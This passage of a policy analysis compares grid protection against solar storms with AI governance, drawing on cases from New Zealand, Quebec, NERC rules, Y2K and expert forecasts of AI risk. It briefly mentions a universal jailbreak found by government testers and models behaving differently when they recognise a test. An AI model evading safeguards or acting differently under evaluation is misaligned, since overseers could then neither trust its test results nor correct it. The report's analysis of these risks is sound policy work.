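The plan improved because Transpower shared its data. It gave physicists at the University of Otago 15 years of measurements, according to Engineering New Zealand's *weathering space weather*. It also increased the number of transformers it monitored from 36 in 2001 to 93 in 2024, whereas TPL-007 lets an American planner rely on a single monitor. In 2022 the researchers modelled extreme storms and found that 13% to 35% of transformers would carry damaging currents for long periods. These transformers were spread across the country,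 but the existing plan covered only the lower South Island.

That August the researchers joined Transpower's operators in the company's simulation room. Whenever someone suggested disconnecting a line, the operators checked whether the grid would stay stable and the researchers checked whether currents would fall at the transformers most at risk. They settled on 24 line disconnections. Some of these removed the only direct connection between two substations, which the researchers would not have considered without the operators' knowledge of the network. In the model, currents fell at 27 of the 30 most exposed transformers.

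Oughton and colleagues allow NZ$250,000 for such a plan, but this figure excludes the years of university research behind it, which a government science fund supported.

New Zealand's national plan had its first real test in May 2024, and no customers lost power. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5 Storm* (Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer in south Dunedin tripped early in the storm, probably because of an old build-up of sulphur rather than the storm, and more current flowed through neighbouring transformers. Control room staff carried out the planned switching in the South Island in about ten minutes. Three hours later, after American forecasters raised their alert to the highest level, the staff did the same in the North Island just as quickly. The email with that alert had reached New Zealand 49 minutes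 after the storm crossed the threshold.

The highest current anyone measured was 113 A, a New Zealand record, at one transformer in Dunedin. Oughton and colleagues compare it with the 200 A that models predicted without the plan, but the 200 A figure is for the transformer next to it. For that second transformer, the peak currents were:

- measured: 99 A
- modelled with the plan: 102 A
- modelled without the plan: 200 A
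- modelled without the plan, if the south Dunedin transformer had stayed in service: 140 A

The plan roughly halved the current at the most exposed site. Across the country, it reduced currents by an average of 12 A at 30 substations and raised them by an average of 3 A at 14 others.

These figures are for the neutral connection, which carries the current of all three phases. Two hundred amperes there is about 67 A per phase, below the 75 A at which NERC requires a heating study, so the transformer might well have survived without the plan. Staff carried out the plan in minutes without cutting off anyone's power, but the storm was only about a tenth as strong as the extreme scenario that Transpower is preparing for, too weak to test whether switching would save the grid in a much larger one. RNZ (2024) reports that the plan for such a storm is to switch off parts of the power system for up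 to 36 hours.

### Sweden and Britain

The brief blackout in southern Sweden in October 2003 cut off about 50,000 customers in Malmö. Oughton and colleagues think it cost a few million dollars at most. The relay responsible had reacted to harmonics, much as Quebec's relays had in 1989 and the one in Christchurch apparently had in 2001. Engineers had published accounts of the Quebec blackout by then, yet utilities in two other countries discovered a similar weakness only when their own equipment tripped. This looks more like the neglect that Kunreuther and Meyer describe, in which people prepare for what has recently happened to them. A low estimate of the risk from extreme storms doesn't explain it well, since a relay costs little to check and reset and ordinary storms can set it off.

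Britain started planning for solar storms without having suffered a disaster from one. Officials took up the risk in 2010, in a review of natural hazards held after ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace. Scientists then wrote a "reasonable worst case" for the national risk assessment, which sets out the emergencies that the government should plan for. The assessment gives everyone the same scenario, but it does not require any company to protect a transformer. Writing a scenario is also far cheaper than changing a grid, so Britain's example shows only that a government can take the first step without a disaster at home.

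The British scenario is much more severe than NERC's. In it, the magnetic field changes by 4,000 to 5,000 nT per minute at latitudes like New Zealand's. Mac Manus and colleagues applied NERC's latitude formula to the observatory near Christchurch and got about 310 nT per minute for a 100-year storm. The May 2024 storm reached 321 nT per minute there, although by size it was only a 1-in-12.5-year event. This supports the Los Alamos objection that NERC's formula reduces a storm's strength too much away from the poles. However, NERC designed the formula for North America, and data from one observatory cannot show how large the error is. The British figure is close to the 4,800 nT per minute that Kappenman assumed, but a worst case for planning does not imply that changes of that size would occur across a whole continent at once.

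### Blocking devices in the United States

American Transmission Company, which runs much of Wisconsin's network, had installed a blocking device by March 2016. No rule required it, and Resilient Societies calculated that NERC's standard would not even have required a heating study there. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from government dams, has also installed the technology. In 2018 GAO found that neutral blocking capacitors had passed operational tests but were not in wide use.

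In comments to FERC giving utilities' reasons, the Edison Electric Institute and five other trade associations called the devices expensive and still experimental, and cited the difficulties American Transmission Company had described in designing, installing and operating its own. They also said that a device at the neutral point of an autotransformer cannot stop induced current from passing between the high-voltage and low-voltage lines, because the two sides share part of one winding and the current can bypass the neutral. The associations still accepted that the devices "may be very helpful in particular cases". The New Zealand benefit-cost study implies something similar, since the first few devices there are worth much more than the rest.

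The same associations expected companies to take equipment offline and cut off customers in a historic storm. They said orderly shutdown "could become a strategic region-wide mitigation activity". One company can plan and carry out such a shutdown in New Zealand, but in the United States many companies would have to agree on who shuts down first.

### New Hampshire's investigation

New Hampshire legislators introduced a bill on transformer vulnerability in January 2026. Its findings cite no storm damage in the state. In March, its supporters, Mattson, Thomas and colleagues (2026), told FERC that they had "just learned in a legislative hearing" that the grid was unprotected. The version the state House passed that month gave the energy department 90 days to start an investigation and let it charge utilities up to $350,000, or about 25 cents per state resident.

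The bill became law in a weaker form. The official record, New Hampshire General Court's *HB1723-FN* (2026), shows that the Senate's finance committee voted 7–0 to send the bill for further study. The full Senate rejected that proposal and passed the bill with New Hampshire Senate's *Amendment 2026-1811s to HB1723* (2026), which removed the charge on utilities and made the investigation depend on "sufficient funding". The House accepted the changes by 186 votes to 153, and Governor Ayotte signed the bill on 10 July.

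The law takes effect in September 2027, and the department could finish as late as December 2028. It can only report and recommend. One question it will study is what, if anything, a state can do about transmission lines that FERC regulates. Healy and Malhotra's work on voters would predict the legislature's reluctance to fund even a small study in advance, though the state may still fund it.

### The first federal exercise

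The US government's first space weather strategy, in October 2015, called for exercises to test the federal response. The first exercise to cover a storm from start to finish was federally funded and took place on 8–9 May 2024. Johns Hopkins APL's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025) describes the scenario, an imaginary storm in January 2028. Two clouds of solar material hit Earth one after the other, and a spacecraft gives about 30 minutes' warning of how severe the second will be. Denver loses power, and inspectors later find damage to a large transformer that supplies its airport.

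More than 35 departments and agencies took part, and they found large gaps:

- The country had no detailed plan across agencies that said who would make the final decision on scarce resources.
- Federal guidance from 2019 had told agencies to assess their own vulnerability to solar storms, but very few had done so.
- People without scientific training struggled to work out from official alerts what would happen on the ground. Emergency managers said they would rather have more information with less certainty.
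- As the imaginary storm grew, the volume of information began to overwhelm participants.

The organisers deliberately left out industry. The Western Area Power Administration attended as a federal agency, but most of the companies that would have to switch lines or cut off customers were absent. The exercise was therefore a better test of how agencies communicate than of whether anyone could protect the grid.

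During the exercise, forecasters happened to issue their first severe storm watch in almost two decades, and the real storm arrived the next day. Emergency managers and forecasters quickly rewrote a daily federal briefing to describe likely effects instead of solar physics. New Zealand's grid operators were by then following a plan they had already practised. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets grid operators against federal agencies, and American grid operators had their own mandatory procedures under EOP-010-1.

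### What the early movers share

Hydro-Québec and Transpower had both suffered a loss from a solar storm, and both worked closely with scientists, in Hydro-Québec's case at its own research institute. Both are also government-owned and own their main grids. Because they share all four features, it is impossible to tell from these two cases which feature mattered.

Hydro-Québec reset its relays within months of the blackout. Transpower had considered the risk low and wrote its first plan only after losing a transformer. A local loss almost certainly prompted the first response in both places. But the transformer loss doesn't explain New Zealand's national plan, which came 21 years later, with no other serious loss in between. The researchers' modelling prompted that plan, and they could do the modelling because Transpower had shared its data.

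Ownership probably matters too, although there is little direct evidence. A company that owns the whole grid can disconnect lines anywhere without negotiating, and it keeps benefits that would otherwise go to neighbouring utilities. A government that owns the company also has to answer to the people who lose power. However, American Transmission Company bought a device without owning a national grid or belonging to a government. South Africa would be a useful test, because its state-owned utility, Eskom, runs the national grid and had several transformers fail after the 2003 storms. If Eskom did little afterwards, a local loss and a single public owner are not enough to make a grid operator act.

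Differences in exposure make the comparison harder to interpret, as they did with Quebec's spending. Storms tend to damage the most exposed grids first, and those grids also have the most reason to pay for protection.

The choice of measures fits NERC's account fairly well. The early movers relied mainly on relay settings, monitoring, operating plans and capacitors that had other uses. Transpower is only now considering blocking devices for key transformers, after two decades of measurement. The timing fits the incentives account better, because several utilities fixed similar faults, which were cheap to fix, only after their own equipment had failed. These cases support the campaigners' account least. Neither Quebec nor New Zealand put its early measures to an industry vote, but both differ from the United States in so many other ways that the absence of a vote explains little by itself.

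## The case for and against applying the lesson to AI

Grid operators share a hazard and an industry with one another but not with AI developers. A lesson from the grid can therefore apply to AI only where the same mechanism operates in both, such as who bears a loss or who drafts a rule.

### Who has made the comparison

Nobody seems to have published a sustained comparison between solar storm protection and AI governance. Writers on AI usually draw on other industries, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* uses aviation and nuclear power. Work that mentions both solar storms and AI is often about the physical link between them. For example, *How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom* discusses how a storm could bring down the grid that data centres depend on.

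NERC comes up more often, as a model for an AI regulator. Christopher Covino, an AI policy fellow, proposes it in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*. He thinks Republicans and industry lobbyists would stop Congress from letting an agency write standards for AI developers, but that both might accept an industry body under federal oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could grow into one. Covino mentions solar storms once, as an example of what NERC's standards cover. He concedes that critics will worry about lax rules, and that the grid's self-regulation "evolved over decades".

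Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) also proposes an industry-funded regulator under a federal agency and lists NERC first among its precedents. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries, hire people who understand the technology and overcome "coordination problems and information asymmetries". Mark Thomas (2026) had made a similar proposal that April, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers.

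Google counts NERC among the bodies that have solved problems like this one, but the history of TPL-007 is a reason for caution. Some specialists in energy law and policy are also more critical of NERC than Google is. *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (2025) calls grid governance excessively private and urges Congress to let FERC modify NERC's standards itself instead of sending them back to NERC. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2025) points out that scholars and policymakers have paid NERC little attention, so anyone who wants to copy it has few evaluations to consult.

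### What the two risks share

The best argument for the comparison is that a utility bears little of the loss from a large blackout, and a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) would likewise bear little of the loss from a disaster its model helped cause. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, its developer might go bankrupt, but the people who fell ill would bear nearly all of the loss. A few companies pay for safeguards that benefit everyone, including people who never use AI. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, warns that companies may lack incentives to account for wider effects on society, and that competition may weaken their attention to safety.

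The companies also hold much of the evidence. Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders also have difficulty checking utilities' repair plans. However, they can experiment with an AI model once it is on sale, which nobody can do with a utility's transformers.

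Experts disagree about the risks from both solar storms and AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, partly because safety takes time to establish. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, calls better governance and technical safety work urgent. Managers and voters have no recent catastrophe of either kind to remember, and research on political neglect suggests that this will delay protection.

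### Where the comparison is weakest

**Developers create the hazard.** The Economist distinguishes between technology that makes people vulnerable to an existing danger, as power grids do with solar storms, and technology that brings new dangers of its own. Advanced AI is mostly of the second kind. No utility earns more when the sun erupts, but a developer earns money from the same models that might cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $10 million and delays a model by a month, which costs the developer $200 million in sales. It lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer would bear 5% of the loss:

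- expected loss averted: 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- the developer's share: 5% × $1 billion = $50 million
- the developer's cost: $10 million + $200 million = $210 million

The developer would pay for the safeguard but would not accept the month's delay, although society would gain from both unless the delay cost customers a great deal. This difference makes underinvestment more likely in AI safety than in grid protection. It also means that governments can restrict the activity that causes the danger, which they cannot do with storms.

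**The routes to an AI catastrophe are contested.** Engineers know how induced current enters a transformer, so New Zealand's planners could compare 12 blocking devices with 34. People who worry about AI disagree about whether the main danger is misuse, malfunction or a system pursuing its own goals, and a safeguard against one may do little about the others. This disagreement makes delay more likely, since every proposal has informed opponents, but it also makes underinvestment harder to establish. Current spending may be more than enough if the feared routes are implausible, and more spending on safeguards may avert little loss if nobody knows which ones work. Research is the exception because it is worth more when people know less. NERC's case for studying the problem before buying equipment is therefore stronger for AI than it was for the grid, and research is the area most plausibly underfunded.

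TPL-007 lets planners go up to five years between assessments, which is tolerable because the sun and the transformers change slowly. AI changes within months, so a safety test of one model may be out of date when the next appears. This is awkward for lawmakers who want to proceed in stages. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has argued for starting with transparency laws and using the resulting evidence to write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this fits badly with his own forecast that "powerful AI" was one or two years away. For comparison, NERC and FERC took almost seven years to get from the first order on solar storms to the fourth version of TPL-007.

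Fast change can also help, because it produces more incidents. Chatham House argues that international rules have usually followed failures such as Chernobyl and have rarely come from foresight alone. Quebec had one great blackout, but AI systems go wrong often enough to keep regulators' attention. Grid risks can change quickly too. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* describes a NERC paper on AI training, which can make a data centre's demand swing by hundreds of megawatts in an instant. NERC drafted its data centre rules quickly, but IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* finds that it has not moved quickly enough against cyberattacks on data centres. On balance, fast change probably makes underinvestment in AI safety more likely, since small incidents may reveal little about failures that only more capable systems could cause.

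**Storms do not adapt to defences.** A blocking device that works in one storm should work in the next of the same size. An AI safeguard has to withstand people who search for gaps, as the institute's testers did, and perhaps AI systems that do the same. A company that pays for protection only once will therefore spend too little. But if attackers defeat each new version of a safeguard within days, spending more on it would be a waste, and the money should go to defences that are harder to evade. Adaptation could therefore increase or reduce underinvestment, depending on how long a particular safeguard lasts.

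### The year 2000 problem

Choosing the grid as the comparison for AI tilts it towards neglect, because grid protection came late. Protection against the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, came on time. From the 1950s, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, estimated that American companies and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs, or $365 per resident. The campaigners' programme of blocking devices for the grid would cost $4 billion, or about $12 per resident.

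Much of the explanation is that a company with faulty software could itself lose records, production and customers. Brown and Campbell expected regulated monopolies such as utilities to have a strong incentive to find every fault, because a failure would be very disruptive and they could pass on the cost. The deadline was also fixed, so no executive could hope that the trouble would come after retirement.

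Anyone who doubted the danger of the Y2K bug could test for it by changing a clock. *Y2K*, an online essay that presents the repairs as a hopeful precedent for AI, draws on an account by the software engineer Martyn Thomas. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant tried a similar test, and its computers shut down the reactor. By then most audit firms had told their clients that they would not approve the accounts without proof that the clients' systems worked.

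Legal liability probably mattered less than people sometimes suppose. Brown and Campbell include the risk of lawsuits in what made a system critical to a company. But *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes how Congress reduced that risk. A 1998 law limited the liability of companies that disclosed information about the problem in good faith, and a 1999 law discouraged frivolous suits. The 1998 law also helped companies share what they had learned, which utilities have done much less with solar storms.

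NERC was the electricity industry's partner in the federal Y2K effort, years before it could enforce standards. An industry body can evidently work to a deadline when its members expect their own equipment to fail on a known date. This is evidence against the idea that industry control always slows protection, and for the explanation based on incentives.

It is less clear whether the country spent the right amount. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery would fail. By the end of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate at least 2,000-fold, to 0.001%. Countries that had done much less also had few problems. The Senate committee still judged the spending necessary, given what people knew beforehand. Martyn Thomas argues that latecomers benefited from others' work, since suppliers had already corrected their products and automated tools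 had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. This is a good explanation for software, but it doesn't justify the early forecasts about chips.

The National Academies found that organisations had great difficulty working out their risks from Y2K, yet they spent heavily. Uncertainty about the size of a danger can therefore lead to overspending as well as neglect. Clarke, in *Y2K’s 25th Anniversary*, recalls that the officials in charge expected critics to accuse them of crying wolf if they succeeded, and the critics did. Anyone who prevented an AI catastrophe could expect the same accusation.

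AI lacks most of what made Y2K easier to solve. An AI catastrophe has no fixed date, and most of the loss would fall on people outside the company responsible. Programmers could test for Y2K failures by setting a computer's clock forward, but evaluators who test an AI model for dangerous abilities cannot see how its successors will behave. The Y2K problem also stayed solved once programmers had fixed it. AI is closer to the grid than to Y2K in the features that seem to have led to spending on Y2K repairs.

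### Resilience as the neglected defence

Utilities cannot prevent solar storms, so they can only build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Some researchers think AI policy relies too much on controlling the models and needs more resilience.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They regard alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one of several defences needed. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when malicious people have access to a dangerous model.

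Kapoor and Narayanan gave fuller reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that restricting access to models relies on a single chokepoint and gains a few months at most before others develop the same abilities. Resilience spreads the defences across society. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find flaws in their own software, and suppliers of synthetic biology products could screen orders for dangerous material. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments have neglected such measures because they require legislators, agencies and many other organisations to act together. Restrictions on AI companies are easier because the executive can impose them alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

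Experience with the grid supports this explanation. Transpower could rewrite one plan for all of New Zealand, but in the United States NERC's solar storm standard covers more than 2,000 companies and agencies. The grid's economic problem also applies more directly to organizations defending against AI-assisted attacks than to AI developers. A hospital or utility that defends itself against these attacks did not create the hazard, but it pays the full cost of protection and shares the benefit with everyone who depends on it.

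It is hard to measure whether resilience is still the most neglected defence. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is more than six times the campaigners' estimate of the cost of protecting American transformers, though committing money does not by itself provide protection. The need for resilience is also growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

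Recovery from a cyberattack or an epidemic, like Quebec's recovery from the 1989 solar storm, depends on enough of society still working. A lasting loss of human control over AI might leave nobody able to carry out a recovery. The case for resilience is therefore strongest for AI misuse and malfunction, and it does not remove the need to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Three tests

The grid's history suggests three places to look for the same dynamics in AI policy. Each could also show that the comparison fails.

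- **Do disputes over probability delay AI rules?** Disagreement about the odds of an extreme storm was a fair reason to hesitate over expensive hardware but not over relay settings. The comparison holds if policymakers cite disagreement among experts to postpone even measures that would be worthwhile on low estimates of the risk. It fails if they adopt those and hold back only the ones that depend on high estimates.
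- **Who bears the cost of AI safety?** The comparison holds if developers, like utilities, pay for safety mainly where it also protects their own business. It fails if courts, insurers or customers make them bear enough of the wider loss to change what they spend.
- **Who writes the rules for AI, and how fast?** On the grid, industry drafting weakened the duties, but the longest delays came before drafting began. The comparison holds if developers' influence weakens the duties in AI rules, or if governments wait years before requiring any. It fails if governments act promptly and correct weak drafts before the technology has moved on.

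## Do disputes over probability delay AI rules?

Estimates of how often a Carrington-size storm occurs differ mainly because researchers fit different curves to much the same measurements. AI forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from, so they rely on judgement, models of how fast AI is improving and tests of current systems. They often can't say exactly why they disagree.

### Asking experts and forecasters

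In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, tried to settle the matter by argument. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with good records of predicting politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams from June to October, wrote out their reasoning and competed for prizes. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came closest. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

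| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers hoped the two groups would converge, but they did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. Among participants who answered a later survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI that can cheaply replace all human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

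The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, but they don't show whose views on long-term risk to believe. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and accuracy had no clear relation to views on long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so.

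More discussion did not help much either. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend 25 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. This may explain some of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, but it can hardly explain the gap between people who had studied the arguments for that long.

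Surveys reach more people but give each of them less time to think. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those they had contacted. They asked different groups about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment:

- from future AI advances: median 5%, mean 16.2%
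- from future AI advances within 100 years: median 5%, mean 14.4%
- from humans' inability to control future AI: median 10%, mean 19.4%

Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the overall risk. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked the question.

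### What newer panels have found

The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the wording. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. If governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, that number fell to five. The 2022 tournament's estimate was far lower, at 0.35%, but its threshold for a catastrophe was much higher. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 2025 study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A three-day blackout across two-thirds of the United States, costing about $125 billion, would meet that definition.

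The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts. In May and June 2026 the panel considered the same catastrophe as the 2022 tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about progress:

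| Progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two figures for 2100 are close to what superforecasters and experts predicted in 2022. Changing one assumption about the next few years therefore shifts the typical expert's forecast by almost as much as the gap between those two groups' forecasts.

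The groups agree much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. A government could use that risk to justify some rules without deciding which group is right about extinction.

Close agreement can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 AI models answered one of the 2023 survey's questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, so they may be repeating the figures that people write most often.

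### Forecasting from the pace of progress

Much depends on how fast AI improves, so forecasters try to measure that directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's finding that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times as fast, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were.

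METR guessed that AI itself now caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. AI alone would then multiply the pace of progress by:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.5 at the top. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public report omits the detailed evidence. Outsiders have to trust the conclusion, as they do with utilities' repair plans.

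The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. They were right to update on such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason to be wary of the model.

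AI forecasters face a difficulty similar to the dispute over how likely extreme solar storms are. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why they no longer wanted to rely on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Forecasters disagreed about whether the trend was exponential or faster, and the choice could lead to "vastly different predictions". However, AI forecasters get new data within months, while storm researchers may wait a century.

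A forecaster who has a date for powerful AI must still judge whether people will be able to control such systems before estimating the probability of catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He published his estimate just after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over the risk of extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the resignation in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

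Ten per cent per decade is about 1% a year, the same as Popik's figure for a catastrophic solar storm. Roodman traced a key number behind the storm forecast to its source and found the mistake, but nobody can check Hubinger's estimate that way because it is a personal judgement. Hubinger sees more of the evidence than most people, so his estimate deserves some weight, but other well-informed people give very different numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10% to 99.9%, and notes that many don't specify a period and that people mean different things by "doom".

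### When the probability changes the decision

A dispute over probability is a good reason to delay a rule only if the answer would change the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Compare two measures with invented costs and effects. A testing and reporting rule costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk. An enforced slowdown costs $1 trillion a year and removes half of it. If p is the chance of catastrophe by 2100, the cost per life saved is:

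yearly cost ÷ (p ÷ 78 × share of risk removed × 800 million)

| Chance by 2100 | Testing rule, per life | Slowdown, per life |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (experts, 2022) | $81,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2.13% (superforecasters, 2022) | $460,000 | $9.2 million |
| 0.12% (sceptics in the later project) | $8.1 million | $160 million |

US agencies commonly treat a measure as worthwhile if it costs no more than about $10 million per life saved. The testing rule meets that standard on all three estimates. The slowdown costs far less than that limit on the experts' estimate, roughly the limit on the superforecasters' and far more on the sceptics'. The sceptics also forecast a worse outcome than the other groups did, so the last row understates the benefit.

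The testing rule passes only because it is assumed to remove 1% of the risk. If it removed none, it would be a waste however likely the danger was. Opponents of a cheap rule would therefore do better to argue that it won't work than that the danger is remote.

Experts' stated priorities fit this pattern. In the 2022 tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent global catastrophes. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. They were split on whether to slow AI progress, a costlier step, with 35% preferring slower progress and 38% faster. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing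 or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys asked different people different questions.

### Capability thresholds and benchmark storms

Regulators can sometimes avoid disputes over probability by setting a test. Grid planners who disagree about how likely another Carrington event is can all use the same benchmark storm, with an electric field of 8 V/km. AI policy can use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold may require a developer to strengthen safeguards if its model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, even if people disagree about how likely such an attack is.

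The benchmark storm still depends on a probability, because NERC chose a storm that it expected once a century. A capability threshold leaves probability out, so it doesn't help determine how much a safeguard is worth. It is also less exact than a limit such as 75 A, because a planner can calculate whether a transformer will carry that current, while a developer has to judge what counts as serious help. A comment published by the news agency AAP on the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes risk management frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks".

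Developers have nonetheless taken precautions on inconclusive evidence. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with stronger safeguards. FERC, by contrast, left the 75 A threshold unchanged when Gaunt's evidence of transformer damage at lower currents was inconclusive.

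Anthropic had to make another such judgement in November 2026. It has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. It already treated its earlier model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

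The doubt is reasonable. If dangerous abilities grow steadily, a developer whose model nearly reaches a threshold knows that the next one may cross it. If they jump, the first model to cross the threshold may be well past it. Faster progress reduces the warning even without a jump. When models gained 15 points a year, they improved by about 7 points between tests six months apart. At 29 points a year they gain more than 14, so a safety margin lasts about half as long. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which power transformers can't do.

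If a test shows that a finished model is far more dangerous than expected, its developer can still add safeguards or keep it off the market. The test comes too late only if the harm happens during training or while the company is using the model internally.

### Have the disputes delayed rules?

The International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* says that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough evidence is also risky. A rule made too early may be useless or aimed at the wrong danger, while waiting may let the harm happen first.

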